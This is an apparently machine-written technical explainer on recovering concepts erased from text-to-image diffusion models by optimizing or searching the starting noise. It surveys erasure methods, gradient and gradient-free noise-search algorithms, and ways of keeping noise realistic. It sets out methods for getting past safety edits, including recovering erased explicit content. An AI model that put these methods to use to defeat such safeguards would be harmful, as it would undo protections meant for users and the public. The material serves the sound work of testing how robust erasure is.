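# Optimizing the starting noise of diffusion models to recover erased concepts

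## How image generators start from noise, and what concept erasure changes

A text-to-image diffusion model produces a picture from a written prompt by starting with random noise and removing it in steps. Concept erasure edits a trained model so that it stops producing a chosen thing, such as parachutes, the style of Van Gogh, or explicit images. The edited copy is called the erased model, and the unedited copy is called the original model. Most erasure research uses Stable Diffusion, which was released openly in 2022.

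Researchers usually test whether a concept has been erased by prompting the model with the concept's name and inspecting the images. Each image starts from random noise, and different noise produces a different image. A stricter test keeps the prompt and the model's weights fixed and searches for starting noise from which the model still generates images of the concept.

### From noise to picture

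Stable Diffusion runs diffusion on a compressed version of the image, which takes much less computation than running it on pixels. In *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021) trained an encoder that shrinks an image to a smaller array, called a latent, and a decoder that turns a latent back into pixels in a single pass. For a 512-by-512 image, the latent in Stable Diffusion 1.4 holds 4 × 64 × 64 = 16,384 numbers. The starting noise, z, is an array of the same shape filled with independent Gaussian random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1. The seed, an integer given to the random number generator, determines this array.

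The denoiser is a neural network that learns to estimate noise. During training it receives the latent x₀ of a real image mixed with Gaussian noise ε:

$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon$$

The fixed number ᾱ_t lies between 0 and 1 and falls as t grows, so almost nothing of the image remains at the last step T. The denoiser's output, ε_θ(x_t, c, t), estimates ε, and training adjusts the weights θ to make the squared error small. Here c is the list of vectors that a text encoder produces from the prompt. These vectors enter the denoiser through cross-attention layers, which compute queries from the image and keys and values from the text. The match between the query from one part of the image and a word's key determines how much of that word's value reaches that part. People who want a word to lose its effect often edit the matrices that compute the keys and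 values.

To make pictures follow the prompt more closely, most systems call the denoiser with the prompt and without it, and exaggerate the difference by a factor w greater than 1. This is classifier-free guidance:

$$\hat\epsilon = \epsilon_\theta(x_t,t) + w\,[\epsilon_\theta(x_t,c,t) - \epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)]$$

The sampler then uses the estimate to take one step towards a clean latent. Song, Meng and Ermon (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Implicit Models*, gave the deterministic version, known as DDIM. (They write α_t for what later papers call ᾱ_t.) One step is

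$$x_{t-1} = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_{t-1}}\left(\frac{x_t - \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\hat\epsilon}{\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}}\right) + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_{t-1}}\,\hat\epsilon$$

The bracket is the sampler's current guess at the finished latent, which it gets by subtracting all the estimated noise at once. The last term puts some of that noise back, enough to match the lower noise level of step t−1. Earlier samplers also added fresh random noise at every step. DDIM sets that term to zero, so once z is fixed nothing random is left. Chain the steps from x_T = z down to x₀, apply the decoder, and the whole procedure is an ordinary function:

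$$x = G_\theta(\text{prompt}, z)$$

With the prompt and weights fixed, the image depends on z alone. Song and colleagues also found that images made from the same z share most of their high-level features whether the sampler takes 20 steps or 1,000, which suggests that z determines much of the content early. Every operation in the chain is differentiable, so G has a gradient with respect to z, which noise optimization follows.

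One-step models such as SD-Turbo replace the loop with a single call to the denoiser. Some newer generators use flow matching, in which the network predicts a velocity (a direction and speed of change for the latent) rather than noise. Concept erasure has been extended to these generators, and *FlowErase-OPD* (2026) describes an older erasure loss rewritten for velocity predictions.

DDIM inversion encodes a finished image into a latent and runs the DDIM steps in reverse to find a starting noise that roughly reproduces the image. The match is approximate because an exact reverse step needs the denoiser's estimate at the next, noisier latent, which hasn't been computed yet, so the procedure uses the estimate at the current latent instead. Using more, smaller steps makes this substitution more accurate. On 32-by-32 test photographs with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, Song and colleagues measured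 a mean squared reconstruction error per value of 0.014 with 10 steps and 0.0001 with 1,000.

### What erasure training minimizes

The obvious way to remove a concept is to filter the training images and retrain the model from scratch. *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues, 2023) reports that training Stable Diffusion 2.0 on filtered data took 150,000 GPU-hours, and the model still produced explicit images. On 4,703 test prompts, a detector flagged 417 explicit images from version 2.0, compared with 796 from version 1.4. The paper's method, Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD), needs 1,000 small updates and no training images.

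ESD turns guidance around. It keeps one frozen copy of the original model and edits another. At a given noisy latent, let p be the frozen copy's noise prediction with a prompt naming the concept, and u its prediction with no prompt. Given the concept prompt, the edited denoiser learns to match this target, where η sets the strength of the erasure:

$$\text{target} = u - \eta\,(p - u)$$

The bracketed term is the direction in which the prompt shifts the image, and the minus sign reverses it. With η = 1, the target is the prompted prediction reflected through the unprompted one. For each update, the edited model partly denoises a new random z under the prompt, and the frozen copy computes the target at that point. A gradient step then reduces the squared difference between the edited model's prediction and the target.

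Many other methods share a simpler template, which Bui, Vuong and colleagues (2024), in *Erasing Undesirable Concepts in Diffusion Models with Adversarial Preservation*, write out. One term makes the edited model's prediction for the erased concept match the original model's prediction for something neutral, such as "a photo" or an empty prompt. Another holds the predictions for some other concept where they were. Seen from the side of the starting noise, the whole family comes to

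$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{z\sim\mathcal N(0,I)}\big[\,\ell_{\text{forget}}(\theta;\text{prompt},z)\,\big] + \lambda\,\ell_{\text{retain}}(\theta)$$

where λ sets how much weight the preservation of everything else receives.

The first term is an average, so a low value limits how common failures are but doesn't rule them out. If the forgetting loss is never negative and averages 0.01, as many as one draw in a hundred could still have a loss of 1. Training only estimates this average, since ESD makes 1,000 updates with one image each and so samples at most 1,000 starting noises from a 16,384-dimensional space. Komaei Koma, Kasaei and colleagues (2026), in *Weeding Out Bad Seeds*, argue that many of those updates are wasted because the concept shows up only in some regions of the noise. If 2% of draws still led to a parachute partway through training, only about 20 of the next 1,000 updates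 would use a picture with a parachute in it. Training for longer is a poor remedy because each update also risks damaging unrelated content.

The model uses the same weights for every starting noise, so an update made at one z also changes the output at others. This is the only reason training on a thousand draws can erase anything. The erasure may therefore also work for noises that training never sampled. The averaging argument gives a reason to expect gaps, but experiments are needed to determine whether a given model has them.

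### The families of erasure methods

Thirteen methods recur in the experiments on starting noise. Six of them fine-tune the denoiser by gradient steps:

- ESD trains predictions away from the concept, as above. Its ESD-x variant changes only the cross-attention layers, and ESD-u changes the rest.
- ACE adds a term for the prediction made without a prompt. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *ACE*, wanted erasure to hold when someone edits an existing picture with words that never name the concept.
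- EAP, the method of Bui and colleagues, looks at each step for the concept that the edit is damaging most, and preserves that one.
- AGE replaces the erased concept with a close relative, for instance one breed of spaniel with another. Bui, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Targets for Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, found that this spares other concepts better than a blank target does.
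- SalUn updates only the weights that matter most to the concept, which Fan, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *SalUn*, pick out by the size of their gradients.
- FMN, short for Forget-Me-Not, shrinks the cross-attention maps that belong to the concept's words.

Closed-form edits replace the training loop with algebra:

- UCE solves a least-squares problem for new key and value matrices, as *Continual Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models by Suppressing Cross-Edit Interference* (2026) summarizes it.
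- RECE alternates such edits with a calculation of the text embedding that would still bring the concept back.

Adapters put the erasure into small added modules:

- RECELER trains lightweight "eraser" modules, with adversarial prompts (wordings optimized to bring the concept back) among its training inputs.
- MACE trains low-rank adapters, which are compact corrections to existing weight matrices, and merges them with a closed-form solution.
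- SPM trains a lightweight adapter together with a term that anchors other concepts.

Two methods have adversarial training at their centre, meaning that they search for inputs that defeat the erasure and train against them:

- AdvUnlearn builds on ESD. It usually edits the text encoder, where, according to *Sparse Autoencoder as a Zero-Shot Classifier for Concept Erasing* (2025), erasure withstood attacks best.
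- STEREO first searches for adversarial prompts and then fine-tunes the model against them, in the description of Lu, Kriplani and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?*

This grouping is rough. ACE trains through low-rank adapters, and RECELER could also go with the adversarially trained methods. The averaging argument also applies unevenly, because UCE never samples starting noise. Its equations constrain how certain layers process a piece of text, but do not guarantee anything about the image produced from any given z. The hardened methods all use textual adversaries, which search for difficult wording but leave the starting noise random.

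### Changing only the noise

The test is to find starting noise z for which G(prompt, z) shows the erased concept, while keeping the erased model and a prompt naming the concept fixed. Noise optimization uses gradients to adjust z, while seed search draws many noise arrays and keeps the ones that work. Unlike the two better-known ways of bringing a concept back, this test changes only the starting noise.

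Prompt attacks test whether some other wording gets past the edit. UnlearnDiffAtk, introduced in *To Generate or Not?* (Zhang, Jia and colleagues, 2023), does this by placing three to five optimized tokens in front of the prompt. Image inversion starts with a picture of the parachute and recovers noise that reproduces it. *The Illusion of Forgetting* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) objects that this requires having the picture beforehand.

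The searches a tester can run depend on their access to the model. A tester with white-box access has the weights and can compute gradients through the model, while one with black-box access sees only its outputs. White-box tests are fair to ESD because Gandikota and colleagues claimed that a model's weights can be published safely after erasure, on the grounds that even a user who has them cannot get around it.

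Control over the starting noise is separate from access to the weights. Komaei Koma, Kasaei and colleagues (2026) point out in *Unlearning at the Starting Line* that optimizing z requires setting the initial latent directly, which prompt-only services generally don't allow. Some interfaces accept a seed, which lets users run a repeatable seed search but not set an arbitrary z. Even services that accept only a prompt normally draw new noise for each request, so a user who submits the same prompt twenty times unintentionally runs a small seed search.

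### Measuring success

Checking whether an erased concept still appears in generated images requires a detector. For objects, this is usually an image classifier such as ResNet-50, trained on ImageNet photographs. Styles and explicit content have their own classifiers. The results depend on the cut-off. In their work on target concepts, Bui and colleagues count a hit either when the concept is the classifier's top prediction or when it is among the top five, and the top-five rule always finds at least as many hits. For explicit content, Komaei Koma and colleagues count an image as a failure when the detector's score exceeds 0.5.

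A detector used to guide a search is unreliable for evaluating the result, because the search may have found an image that exploits the detector's errors (reward hacking). *Weeding Out Bad Seeds* therefore uses one classifier to guide training and a different one to evaluate the results. For objects, it uses InceptionV3 for training and ResNet-50 for evaluation.

The attack success rate is the share of attempts in which the detector finds the erased concept. Two such rates are comparable only if they define an attempt the same way. If each random z brings back the concept with probability 5%, the rate per image is 5%. If each prompt gets twenty independent draws and counts as broken after a single hit, the same model has a rate per prompt of 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. A related figure, the re-emergence rate, is calculated only on prompts that passed a test with one seed. It is the share of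 images from those prompts that show the concept under new seeds.

The CLIP score measures how similar an image is to a piece of text, using a network trained to match images with captions. Papers report it either as a fraction near 0.3 or multiplied by 100. A low score between the output and the erased concept's name counts in favour of the erasure, as does a high score on unrelated prompts, which means the rest of the model still works. In an attack, a high score between the recovered image and the prompt is evidence that the image shows what the prompt describes.

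CLIP scores and classifiers can give opposite rankings of erasure methods. When Lu and colleagues gave erased models ordinary prompts for the missing concepts, ESD-x had a CLIP score of 21.1, and a model edited by gradient ascent (training that directly lowers the concept's likelihood) had 24.3. The lower score suggests that ESD-x erased the concepts better, but a classifier found them in 3.6% of its images and only 0.6% of the gradient ascent model's.

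## Theory: tracing a concept score back to the starting noise

Noise optimization treats the starting noise z as 16,384 adjustable numbers. The tester picks a concept score r, such as the logarithm of a classifier's probability for "parachute", and tries to solve

$$\max_z\; r\big(G_\theta(\text{prompt}, z)\big)$$

The search starts from a random z and repeatedly moves it a small step along the gradient of the score with respect to z, which is the direction that raises the score fastest. Calculating this gradient takes most of the computation, because the score depends on the finished image, and producing that image from z takes about fifty denoiser calls.

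### The chain rule through the sampler

A DDIM step can be rearranged as

$$x_{t-1} = f_t(x_t) = a_t x_t + b_t\,\hat\epsilon(x_t,t)$$

where the noise schedule fixes the numbers a_t and b_t. If D is the decoder, the score is a nest of functions, r(D(f₁(f₂(… f_T(z) …)))). By the chain rule, the derivative of such a nest is the product of the derivatives of its layers, each taken at the value that layer received. For step t the derivative is a matrix, J_t, whose entries give the change in each output number per unit change in each input number:

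$$J_t = a_t I + b_t\,\frac{\partial \hat\epsilon}{\partial x_t}, \qquad \nabla_z r = J_T^{\top} J_{T-1}^{\top}\cdots J_1^{\top}\, J_D^{\top}\,\nabla_x r$$

Each J_t has about 268 million entries, but software never constructs the full matrix. Backpropagation starts with the rightmost term, which holds the effect of each pixel on the score, and applies one transposed matrix at a time, so it carries only a single array back towards z.

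A toy case with one number in place of the image shows the arithmetic. Let the "sampler" have two steps, x₁ = 0.9z + 0.2 and x₀ = x₁², and let the score be r = −(x₀ − 4)², which is highest when x₀ = 4. Starting from z = 1, the forward pass gives x₁ = 1.1, x₀ = 1.21 and r = −7.78. The three derivatives are

- dr/dx₀ = −2(x₀ − 4) = 5.58
- dx₀/dx₁ = 2x₁ = 2.2
- dx₁/dz = 0.9

and their product is about 11.05. A step of size 0.02 moves z to 1 + 0.02 × 11.05 ≈ 1.22. The forward pass now gives x₀ ≈ 1.69, and the score has risen to −5.35. Further steps of the same size carry z towards 2, where x₀ = 4.

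### Why memory grows, and the ways round it

The second factor in the toy case is 2x₁, so the backward pass needs the value x₁ = 1.1 from the forward pass. In a real denoiser, it needs intermediate values (activations) from every layer. Standard software therefore stores the activations from every denoiser call until the backward pass has used them, and memory grows in proportion to the number of steps. Classifier-free guidance calls the denoiser twice per step, which doubles the total. *End-to-End Diffusion Latent Optimization Improves Classifier Guidance* (Wallace, Gokul and colleagues, 2023) puts the memory for 50 steps at close to a terabyte, or roughly 20 GB per step. *DITTO* (Novack, McAuley and colleagues, 2024), a paper on steering music generators through their starting noise, reports that even two or three steps can exhaust a GPU's memory.

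**Gradient checkpointing** discards the activations and recalculates them during the backward pass. Novack and colleagues save only the small latent x_t at each step. The program then works backward one step at a time, rerunning the denoiser on the saved latent to rebuild that step's activations, passing the gradient through and freeing the memory. This adds one forward call per step, which roughly doubles the number of model calls. On their music model, going from 20 sampling steps to 50 raised memory only from 5.00 to 5.09 GB.

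Fifty latents of 16,384 numbers take up only about 3 MB, so there is little reason not to save them during checkpointing. Wallace and colleagues had described checkpointing as needing far more computation, growing by a factor equal to the number of steps if memory is held constant. That is about right for a program that keeps only z, since it must rerun the sampler from the start to recover each latent, which takes 50 + 49 + … + 1 = 1,275 calls instead of 50.

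**An invertible sampler** needs no saved latents, because it can recalculate each one from the next. Ordinary DDIM can't do this exactly, for the reason that makes DDIM inversion approximate. The method of Wallace and colleagues, Direct Optimization of Diffusion Latents (DOODL), uses a sampler called EDICT, which carries two copies of the latent, x and y, and updates each from the other:

$$x' = a_t x_t + b_t\,\hat\epsilon(y_t), \qquad y' = a_t y_t + b_t\,\hat\epsilon(x')$$

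$$x_{t-1} = p\,x' + (1-p)\,y', \qquad y_{t-1} = p\,y' + (1-p)\,x_{t-1}$$

The second line mixes the copies, with p = 0.93, to stop them drifting apart. Each of the four updates changes one copy using only the other, which it leaves unchanged, so the program can undo the updates in reverse order.

EDICT makes two denoiser updates at every step. When Novack and colleagues compared DOODL with their checkpointed method, DOODL took a little over twice as long per optimization update, used 8.3 GB instead of 5.0, and needed about as many updates to converge. EDICT is also less convenient for testing an erased model because people normally run a different sampler. A starting noise that brings back a parachute under EDICT still has to be tried under DDIM, whereas checkpointing works with the usual sampler unchanged.

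**A one-step estimate** avoids the long chain by scoring a rough guess at the finished picture, which the bracket in the DDIM formula provides after a single denoiser call. The guess is worst at the starting noise, because almost nothing in z yet determines the details of the picture. Wallace and colleagues illustrate this with the prompt "A kangaroo in a field", which gives a very different result from one step than from fifty. The gradient of the score shows how to change z to improve the rough guess, but the same change may affect the finished picture differently after the remaining 49 steps.

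*RadAG* (2026) describes two methods that simplify further, QGF and FlowChef. Both take the score's gradient at the estimated clean image and replace the derivative of the estimate with the identity matrix, so they never backpropagate through the generator. In the toy case, dropping the sampler's derivatives gives 5.58 at z = 1, which has the right sign but is half the size of the true gradient. At z = −1 the true gradient is 7.02 × (−1.4) × 0.9 ≈ −8.85, while the shortcut gives +7.02 and moves z the wrong way. The toy case overstates the error of real methods, which apply the shortcut repeatedly during sampling, where the estimate improves as the noise falls.

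The benefit of an exact gradient depends on the score. On prompts describing implausible scenes, human raters judged DOODL's images faithful to the prompt more often than images from one-step guidance, by 6%. On attractiveness, raters were almost evenly split, preferring DOODL in 48% of comparisons and one-step guidance in 45%. Wallace and colleagues suggest that the aesthetic scorer gives higher scores to vivid colour and contrast, which a rough gradient can produce. By the same reasoning, an erased painting style might be easier to recover with a rough gradient than an erased object would be, though this comparison doesn't test that.

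**One-step models** shorten the chain itself. This saves memory and also addresses a problem that checkpointing does not, which is that a gradient passing through many denoising steps can vanish or explode (*CARINOX*, 2025). Over fifty steps, shrinking by 10% per step would leave 0.5% of the gradient, and growing by 10% per step would enlarge it more than a hundredfold. Novack and colleagues saw signs of this problem when they lengthened sampling from 20 steps to 50. The error in following a target loudness curve rose from 4.8 to 7.6, which they thought was probably due to the longer chain.

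For erasure research, this approach works only if the model under test is already a one-step model. Most erased models are edited copies of Stable Diffusion 1.4, which samples in many steps. A one-step substitute would be a different network, and its erasure might have different gaps.

Researchers who fine-tune generators face the same memory problem. *FP4 Explore, BF16 Train* (2026) lists two of their other remedies. Truncated backpropagation follows the gradient through only some of the steps, and the adjoint method computes the gradient by solving a companion equation backwards along the sampling path. Truncating to the last few steps still gives the weights a gradient, because they act at every step. It cannot be used to optimize the starting noise, because z enters only at the first step and cutting the chain anywhere leaves z with no gradient.

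### Three algorithms

DOODL, Direct Noise Optimization and ReNO all solve the maximization problem above, but they were designed to improve ordinary generation rather than to test erasure. The goal was images that match the prompt more closely or look more attractive, or, in one DOODL experiment, better images of rare species that Stable Diffusion draws badly.

DOODL (2023) runs on Stable Diffusion 1.4. One round goes as follows:

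1. Copy z into both of EDICT's latents and run 50 steps, which gives a pair of images.
2. Cut 16 random crops from each image and average the loss over them.
3. Backpropagate the loss to z, rebuilding the latents on the way.
4. Multiply by the learning rate, clip every entry to between −0.001 and 0.001, and add 0.9 times the previous update (momentum).
5. Apply the update with a small random jolt, average the two latents, and rescale the result to the length of the original z.

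The jolt has a standard deviation of 0.01 per entry, ten times the largest value that clipping allows. The gradient can still have the larger overall effect because it points in related directions from round to round, while the jolts largely cancel out.

Wallace and colleagues changed the noise rather than the pixels because gradient steps on pixels can raise a classifier's score without visibly changing the picture, as in adversarial examples. A change in z has to pass through the whole generator, and they expected this to turn it into a change of content. This protection is incomplete. They found that DOODL warps or deforms content more often than one-step guidance does, and Novack and colleagues found that it lowered audio quality and agreement with the text while improving the match to the target.

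Tang, Peng and colleagues (2024) introduced Direct Noise Optimization in *Inference-Time Alignment of Diffusion Models with Direct Noise Optimization*. The method uses checkpointing and the Adam optimizer with a learning rate of 0.01. On Stable Diffusion 1.5 with 50 steps, a run needs about 15 to 20 GB of memory. Unusually, Tang and colleagues turn the DDIM sampler's random term back on, so that fresh noise enters at each step, and optimize all of that noise along with z. This gives them about 800,000 numbers to adjust instead of 16,384. They prove that the best achievable score is at least as high as with z alone, since the larger set of noises can reproduce any deterministic run. The proof doesn't cover speed, but in their experiments the score also rose faster.

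If the search adjusts noise at every step, recovering a parachute shows that some sequence of random draws makes the erased model generate one, but not that a starting noise alone could do so under the deterministic sampler. Setting the random term to zero restores this narrower test of the starting noise, and the rest of the algorithm still works.

Tang and colleagues also compared their method with drawing many samples and keeping the best. Ten minutes of random draws raised the aesthetic score from an average of 5.37 to 6.53, while three minutes of noise optimization raised it to 7.20. The optimizer and the evaluation used the same scorer, so part of the difference may be reward hacking.

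*ReNO* (Eyring, Karthik and colleagues, 2024), short for Reward-based Noise Optimization, works on one-step models such as SD-Turbo. It updates z by gradient ascent on the sum of the CLIP score, the scores from three models trained to predict which images people prefer, and a small term that keeps the length of z typical of Gaussian noise. It clips the gradient to a length of 0.1 and uses a learning rate of 5, so the first update moves z by at most 0.5, while a typical z has a length of about 128. After 50 rounds, it returns the best-scoring image of the whole run.

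Combining scores worked better than using the CLIP score alone. With CLIP alone, SD-Turbo's accuracy at giving objects the right colours rose from 0.55 to 0.66, but the images' aesthetic rating fell from 5.65 to 5.48. With all four scores, the accuracy reached 0.78 and the rating 5.70. To check for reward hacking, Eyring and colleagues left each score out of the search in turn and measured it afterwards. On SD-Turbo, the omitted score still improved in 80% to 95% of images. A tester could run the same check with several parachute detectors.

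The same paper compares ReNO directly with DOODL, using the CLIP score as the only target. ReNO on SD-Turbo raised the score by 0.12 and needed 10 GB of memory. DOODL on the 50-step Stable Diffusion 2.1 raised it by 0.03 and needed 40 GB. Both the generators and the algorithms differ, so the gap can't be attributed to the shorter chain alone. Another result suggests a partial way around the restriction to one-step models. FLUX-schnell can run in one step or four, and the improvement from optimizing z through one step carried over when the same z was given to the four-step sampler. Both settings use the same network, so this is only weak evidence that optimized noise would transfer between separately trained models.

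The mathematics is the same whether or not anyone has edited the weights, so a tester can apply these algorithms to an erased model by replacing r with a concept score. The search starts from a worse position, though, because an erased model's first image may contain no trace of a parachute, whereas an ordinary model's image of "a yellow reindeer and a blue elephant" usually gets part of the scene right. The form of the score matters when the concept is missing. If a classifier assigns the parachute a probability of 0.001, the slope of that probability with respect to the classifier's raw output is also about 0.001, whereas the slope of its logarithm is close to 1.

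### What the improvement theorem promises

Tang and colleagues prove that gradient steps on the noise raise the average score, under two conditions. The first is smoothness: there must be a number L such that the gradients at any two noises z and z′ differ by at most L times the distance between them. The second is that the step size ℓ is below 2/L. Let p_k be the distribution of images that results from drawing z at random and taking k gradient steps. Then

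$$\mathbb{E}_{p_{k+1}}[r] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{p_k}[r] + \Big(\ell - \frac{\ell^2 L}{2}\Big)\,\mathbb{E}\,\big\|\nabla_z r\big\|^2$$

Because the score r is L-smooth, a move of length d leaves it at most Ld²/2 below its linear approximation. A gradient step has length ℓ‖∇r‖ and raises the linear approximation by ℓ‖∇r‖². Subtracting the largest possible shortfall gives the bracket in the formula. This bound holds for every starting noise z, so averaging over z gives the theorem.

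In the toy case, L is about 25.9 between z = 1 and z = 2, so the step size should stay below 0.077. With a step size of 0.02, the formula guarantees a gain of at least 1.81, and the actual gain is 2.43. A step size of 0.2 from the same point overshoots to z = 3.21, and the score drops to −30.7.

Nobody knows L for a real generator combined with a real classifier. Tang and colleagues defend the assumption by citing observations that images change smoothly with the noise. Their experiments use Adam, which rescales each coordinate's step, while the theorem covers only plain gradient ascent. The guarantee applies only to the score. The picture may still be unrealistic, z may no longer resemble ordinary noise, and the score may still be too low for a detector to find the concept.

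Nor does it promise the best possible score, because improvement stops wherever the gradient is zero. Tang and colleagues separate three ways in which this can happen:

- The scorer is flat at the current image, for instance at a local peak.
- The generator is flat, so that small changes in z leave the image as it is. The toy case has such a point at z = −2/9, where x₁ = 0 and the score is −16, lower than at any nearby z.
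- Both respond, but at right angles. In their example the generator can only produce points on a horizontal line and the score is height, so the scorer's gradient points straight up while every available move goes sideways.

If a concept were completely erased, the third case would occur at every starting noise. The scorer would reward a parachute, but the generator could not move towards one. A local dead end looks the same from a single start, so one failed search is weak evidence that the concept is gone, and testers need many starts. *CARINOX* combines gradient refinement with several initial noises for this reason.

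In *Gradient-Free Noise Optimization for Reward Alignment in Generative Models*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) built a two-dimensional example where following the gradient led to poor local peaks in the reward. An ideal sampler would have put 67% of the images in the group with the highest reward. Gradient updates put only 38% there, and the average reward fell below that of unoptimized samples. The theorem rules out such a drop, so the experiment presumably broke its conditions, perhaps because the steps were too large for such an uneven reward landscape.

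### When the scorer has no gradient

Some scorers return only a number. The detector may sit behind an online service, or it may be a pipeline that counts objects and reports a whole number. *Unified Control for Inference-Time Guidance of Denoising Diffusion Models* (2025) gives two ways out: train a differentiable stand-in for the scorer, or estimate the gradient from scores alone. The usual estimate writes R(z) for the score of the image made from z, adds small random perturbations ε₁ to ε_N, and weights each one by its result:

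$$\hat g(z) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\frac{R(z+\delta\epsilon_n)-\bar R}{\delta}\,\epsilon_n$$

Here R̄ is the mean of the N scores, and subtracting it reduces the random error. z moves towards perturbations that raise the score and away from those that lower it. With δ = 0.1 and perturbations of +1 and −1, the toy case gives scores of −6.68 and −8.88 and an estimate of 11.02, close to the true 11.05.

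That accuracy depends on having only one dimension. Chang and Ye (2026) explain in *Manifold-Constrained Initial Noise Optimization for Efficient Generative Model Alignment* that N has to grow in proportion to the number of dimensions, and nobody generates 16,384 images for each update. With few samples, the errors slow the search, and Chang and Ye often saw them push z so far from ordinary noise that the image collapsed. *Spectral Evolution Search* (2026) also gives high dimension as the reason that searches treating every direction of the noise alike are inefficient.

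Flat scores cause a separate failure. Suppose the detector reports only "parachute" or "no parachute", and none of the perturbed images contains one. All the scores are equal, and the estimated gradient is exactly zero. Chang and Ye's method, ZeNOVA, smooths the score by averaging over a neighbourhood of z:

$$V_\sigma(z) = \lambda \log \mathbb{E}_{\epsilon}\Big[\exp\big(R(\sqrt{1-\sigma^2}\,z+\sigma\epsilon)/\lambda\big)\Big]$$

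λ controls how strongly the best samples dominate the average. The search begins with σ near 1, where the samples are almost fresh random draws, and shrinks σ as it finds promising regions. ZeNOVA also makes occasional jumps to fresh random noise. When the task was to make the image contain legible text, the full method scored 0.51, compared with 0.44 without the jumps and 0.38 without the jumps or the smoothing. On two preference scores that vary more gradually, removing the smoothing made little difference. Smoothing still needs at least one sample with a higher score than the rest, so it can't help if every sample is scored as "no parachute".

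If the tester has the generator's weights and only the scorer is closed, estimating the whole gradient is wasteful. Tang and colleagues estimate just the scorer's part and backpropagate exactly through the generator. Their first version, Hybrid-1, adds random noise to the finished image and queries the scorer. It did poorly with an aesthetic scorer, which isn't built for noisy pictures. Hybrid-2 perturbs z instead, generates a proper image x_i from each perturbed noise, and computes

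$$\hat h = \frac{1}{q}\sum_{i=1}^{q}\big(r(x_i)-r(x)\big)\,(x_i - x)$$

Hybrid-2 then sends ĥ back through the generator in place of the scorer's true gradient. Tang and colleagues describe ĥ as approximately proportional to that gradient. For small perturbations, it is more precisely JJᵀ∇r, the gradient filtered through the changes the generator can make, where J is the derivative of the image with respect to z. On average, the resulting update still points in a direction that increases the score. With equal time per update, Hybrid-2 improved fastest on both scores the team tried, using four samples per update compared with sixteen for the fully estimated gradient. The exact gradient, where available, needed far fewer updates than any of the estimates.

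Methods that estimate the whole gradient need less access to the model. *Trust-Region Noise Search for Black-Box Alignment of Diffusion and Flow Models* (2026) notes that they treat both the generator and the scorer as black boxes. The tester must still be able to set the starting noise z. At each of 200 steps, Kim and colleagues' method, ZeNO, generates images from 16 variations of the current noise and weights each perturbation by how far its score is above or below the average. This takes 3,200 images in all. On the one-step model DMD2, ZeNO scored 22.7 on PickScore, one of the preference models in ReNO. Two methods that used true gradients and the same number of generator calls scored 21.8 and 22.6.

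Chang and Ye's results give less support to estimated gradients. When they optimized PickScore on SDXL-Turbo, ReNO, which uses true gradients, reached 25.1, while ZeNOVA, which estimates them, reached 23.5. But on a second preference score that neither search had used, ReNO scored 0.78 and ZeNOVA 1.03, which suggests that part of ReNO's gain came from reward hacking. The choice of generator also matters. On DMD2, with a different preference score as the target, ReNO did worse than keeping the best of many random draws.

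With the same number of generator calls on SDXL-Turbo, independent random draws also beat ZeNO at placing objects correctly relative to each other (0.90 against 0.68), though ZeNO did better at producing the right number of objects (0.96 against 0.93). Kim and colleagues attribute ZeNO's weaker placement result to its dependence on its starting point, since each round searches only near the current noise.

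## Theory: keeping optimized noise close to ordinary noise

Gradient steps can turn the starting noise z into an array that a random number generator would practically never produce. The denoiser learned from Gaussian noise, so its output for other inputs is unpredictable. If a model whose parachute concept was erased generates a parachute from such an array, the image is weak evidence about what the model does in normal use. Noise optimizers therefore include safeguards that keep z close to ordinary noise.

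### Why random noise lies near a sphere

The length of z is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Each squared entry has mean 1 and variance 2. For D = 16,384 independent entries, the sum has mean 16,384 and standard deviation √(2D) ≈ 181, about 1% of the mean. Taking the square root halves the relative spread, so the length is about 128, with a standard deviation of about 0.7. More than 99% of draws have a length between 126 and 130, so they lie in a thin shell around the sphere of radius 128.

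The probability density seems to contradict this. Its logarithm is

$$\log p(z) = -\frac{D}{2}\log 2\pi - \frac{\|z\|^2}{2}$$

which is highest, at about −15,056, when every entry is zero. On the sphere it is only −23,248. Draws still never land near zero, because there is so little room there. The area of a sphere of radius r grows as r^(D−1), so doubling the radius from 64 to 128 multiplies the area by 2^16,383, while the density falls by a factor of only about 2^8,864. Ordinary noise therefore has a typical log density, around −23,248 with a standard deviation of about 90, and a much higher value is as suspicious as a much lower one.

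### The right length is not enough

When Tang and colleagues gave Stable Diffusion 1.5 an all-zero starting noise and the prompt "black duck", the image showed nothing recognizable. Less extreme departures from ordinary noise also cause problems. The average of two random draws has a length of about 90, and Bodin, Stere and colleagues (2024) note in *Linear combinations of latents in generative models* that such points between draws can produce implausible images, including an entirely green one.

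An array can also fail even when its length is typical of random noise. If all 16,384 entries equal 1, the length is exactly 128 and the log density is exactly the average for random noise. Bodin and colleagues tried constant arrays, scaled to the most likely length, on Stable Diffusion and on the flow-matching model Stable Diffusion 3. Neither model produced a proper image. Random draws rescaled to the same length worked normally, so the constant entries caused the failure.

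Noise can give a poor image even when its entries have the right bell-shaped distribution. Tang and colleagues drew a quarter of the numbers at random and repeated them four times to fill the array, which again gave a poor image. Sorting a random draw from smallest to largest would be another example. It leaves the length, the density and the histogram of values unchanged, but replaces the noise with a smooth ramp.

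Noise that produces a good image is not necessarily ordinary. Bodin and colleagues inverted 200 photographs to recover their starting noise, then applied the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between the distribution of an array's entries and the Gaussian curve. Many of the recovered noises reproduced their photograph well but failed the test, and blends of these noises often gave low-quality images. *Addressing degeneracies in latent interpolation for diffusion models* (2025) also reports that averaging many inverted noises can ruin the image, even after correcting the average's length.

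### Reward hacking in noise space

Tang and colleagues distinguish two forms of reward hacking. In the first, optimization exploits a shortcut in the scorer. For example, a parachute classifier might respond to striped fabric against a blue sky, which the generator can draw from ordinary noise. In the second, z drifts to a region that random draws never reach, and the generator produces images outside its normal range.

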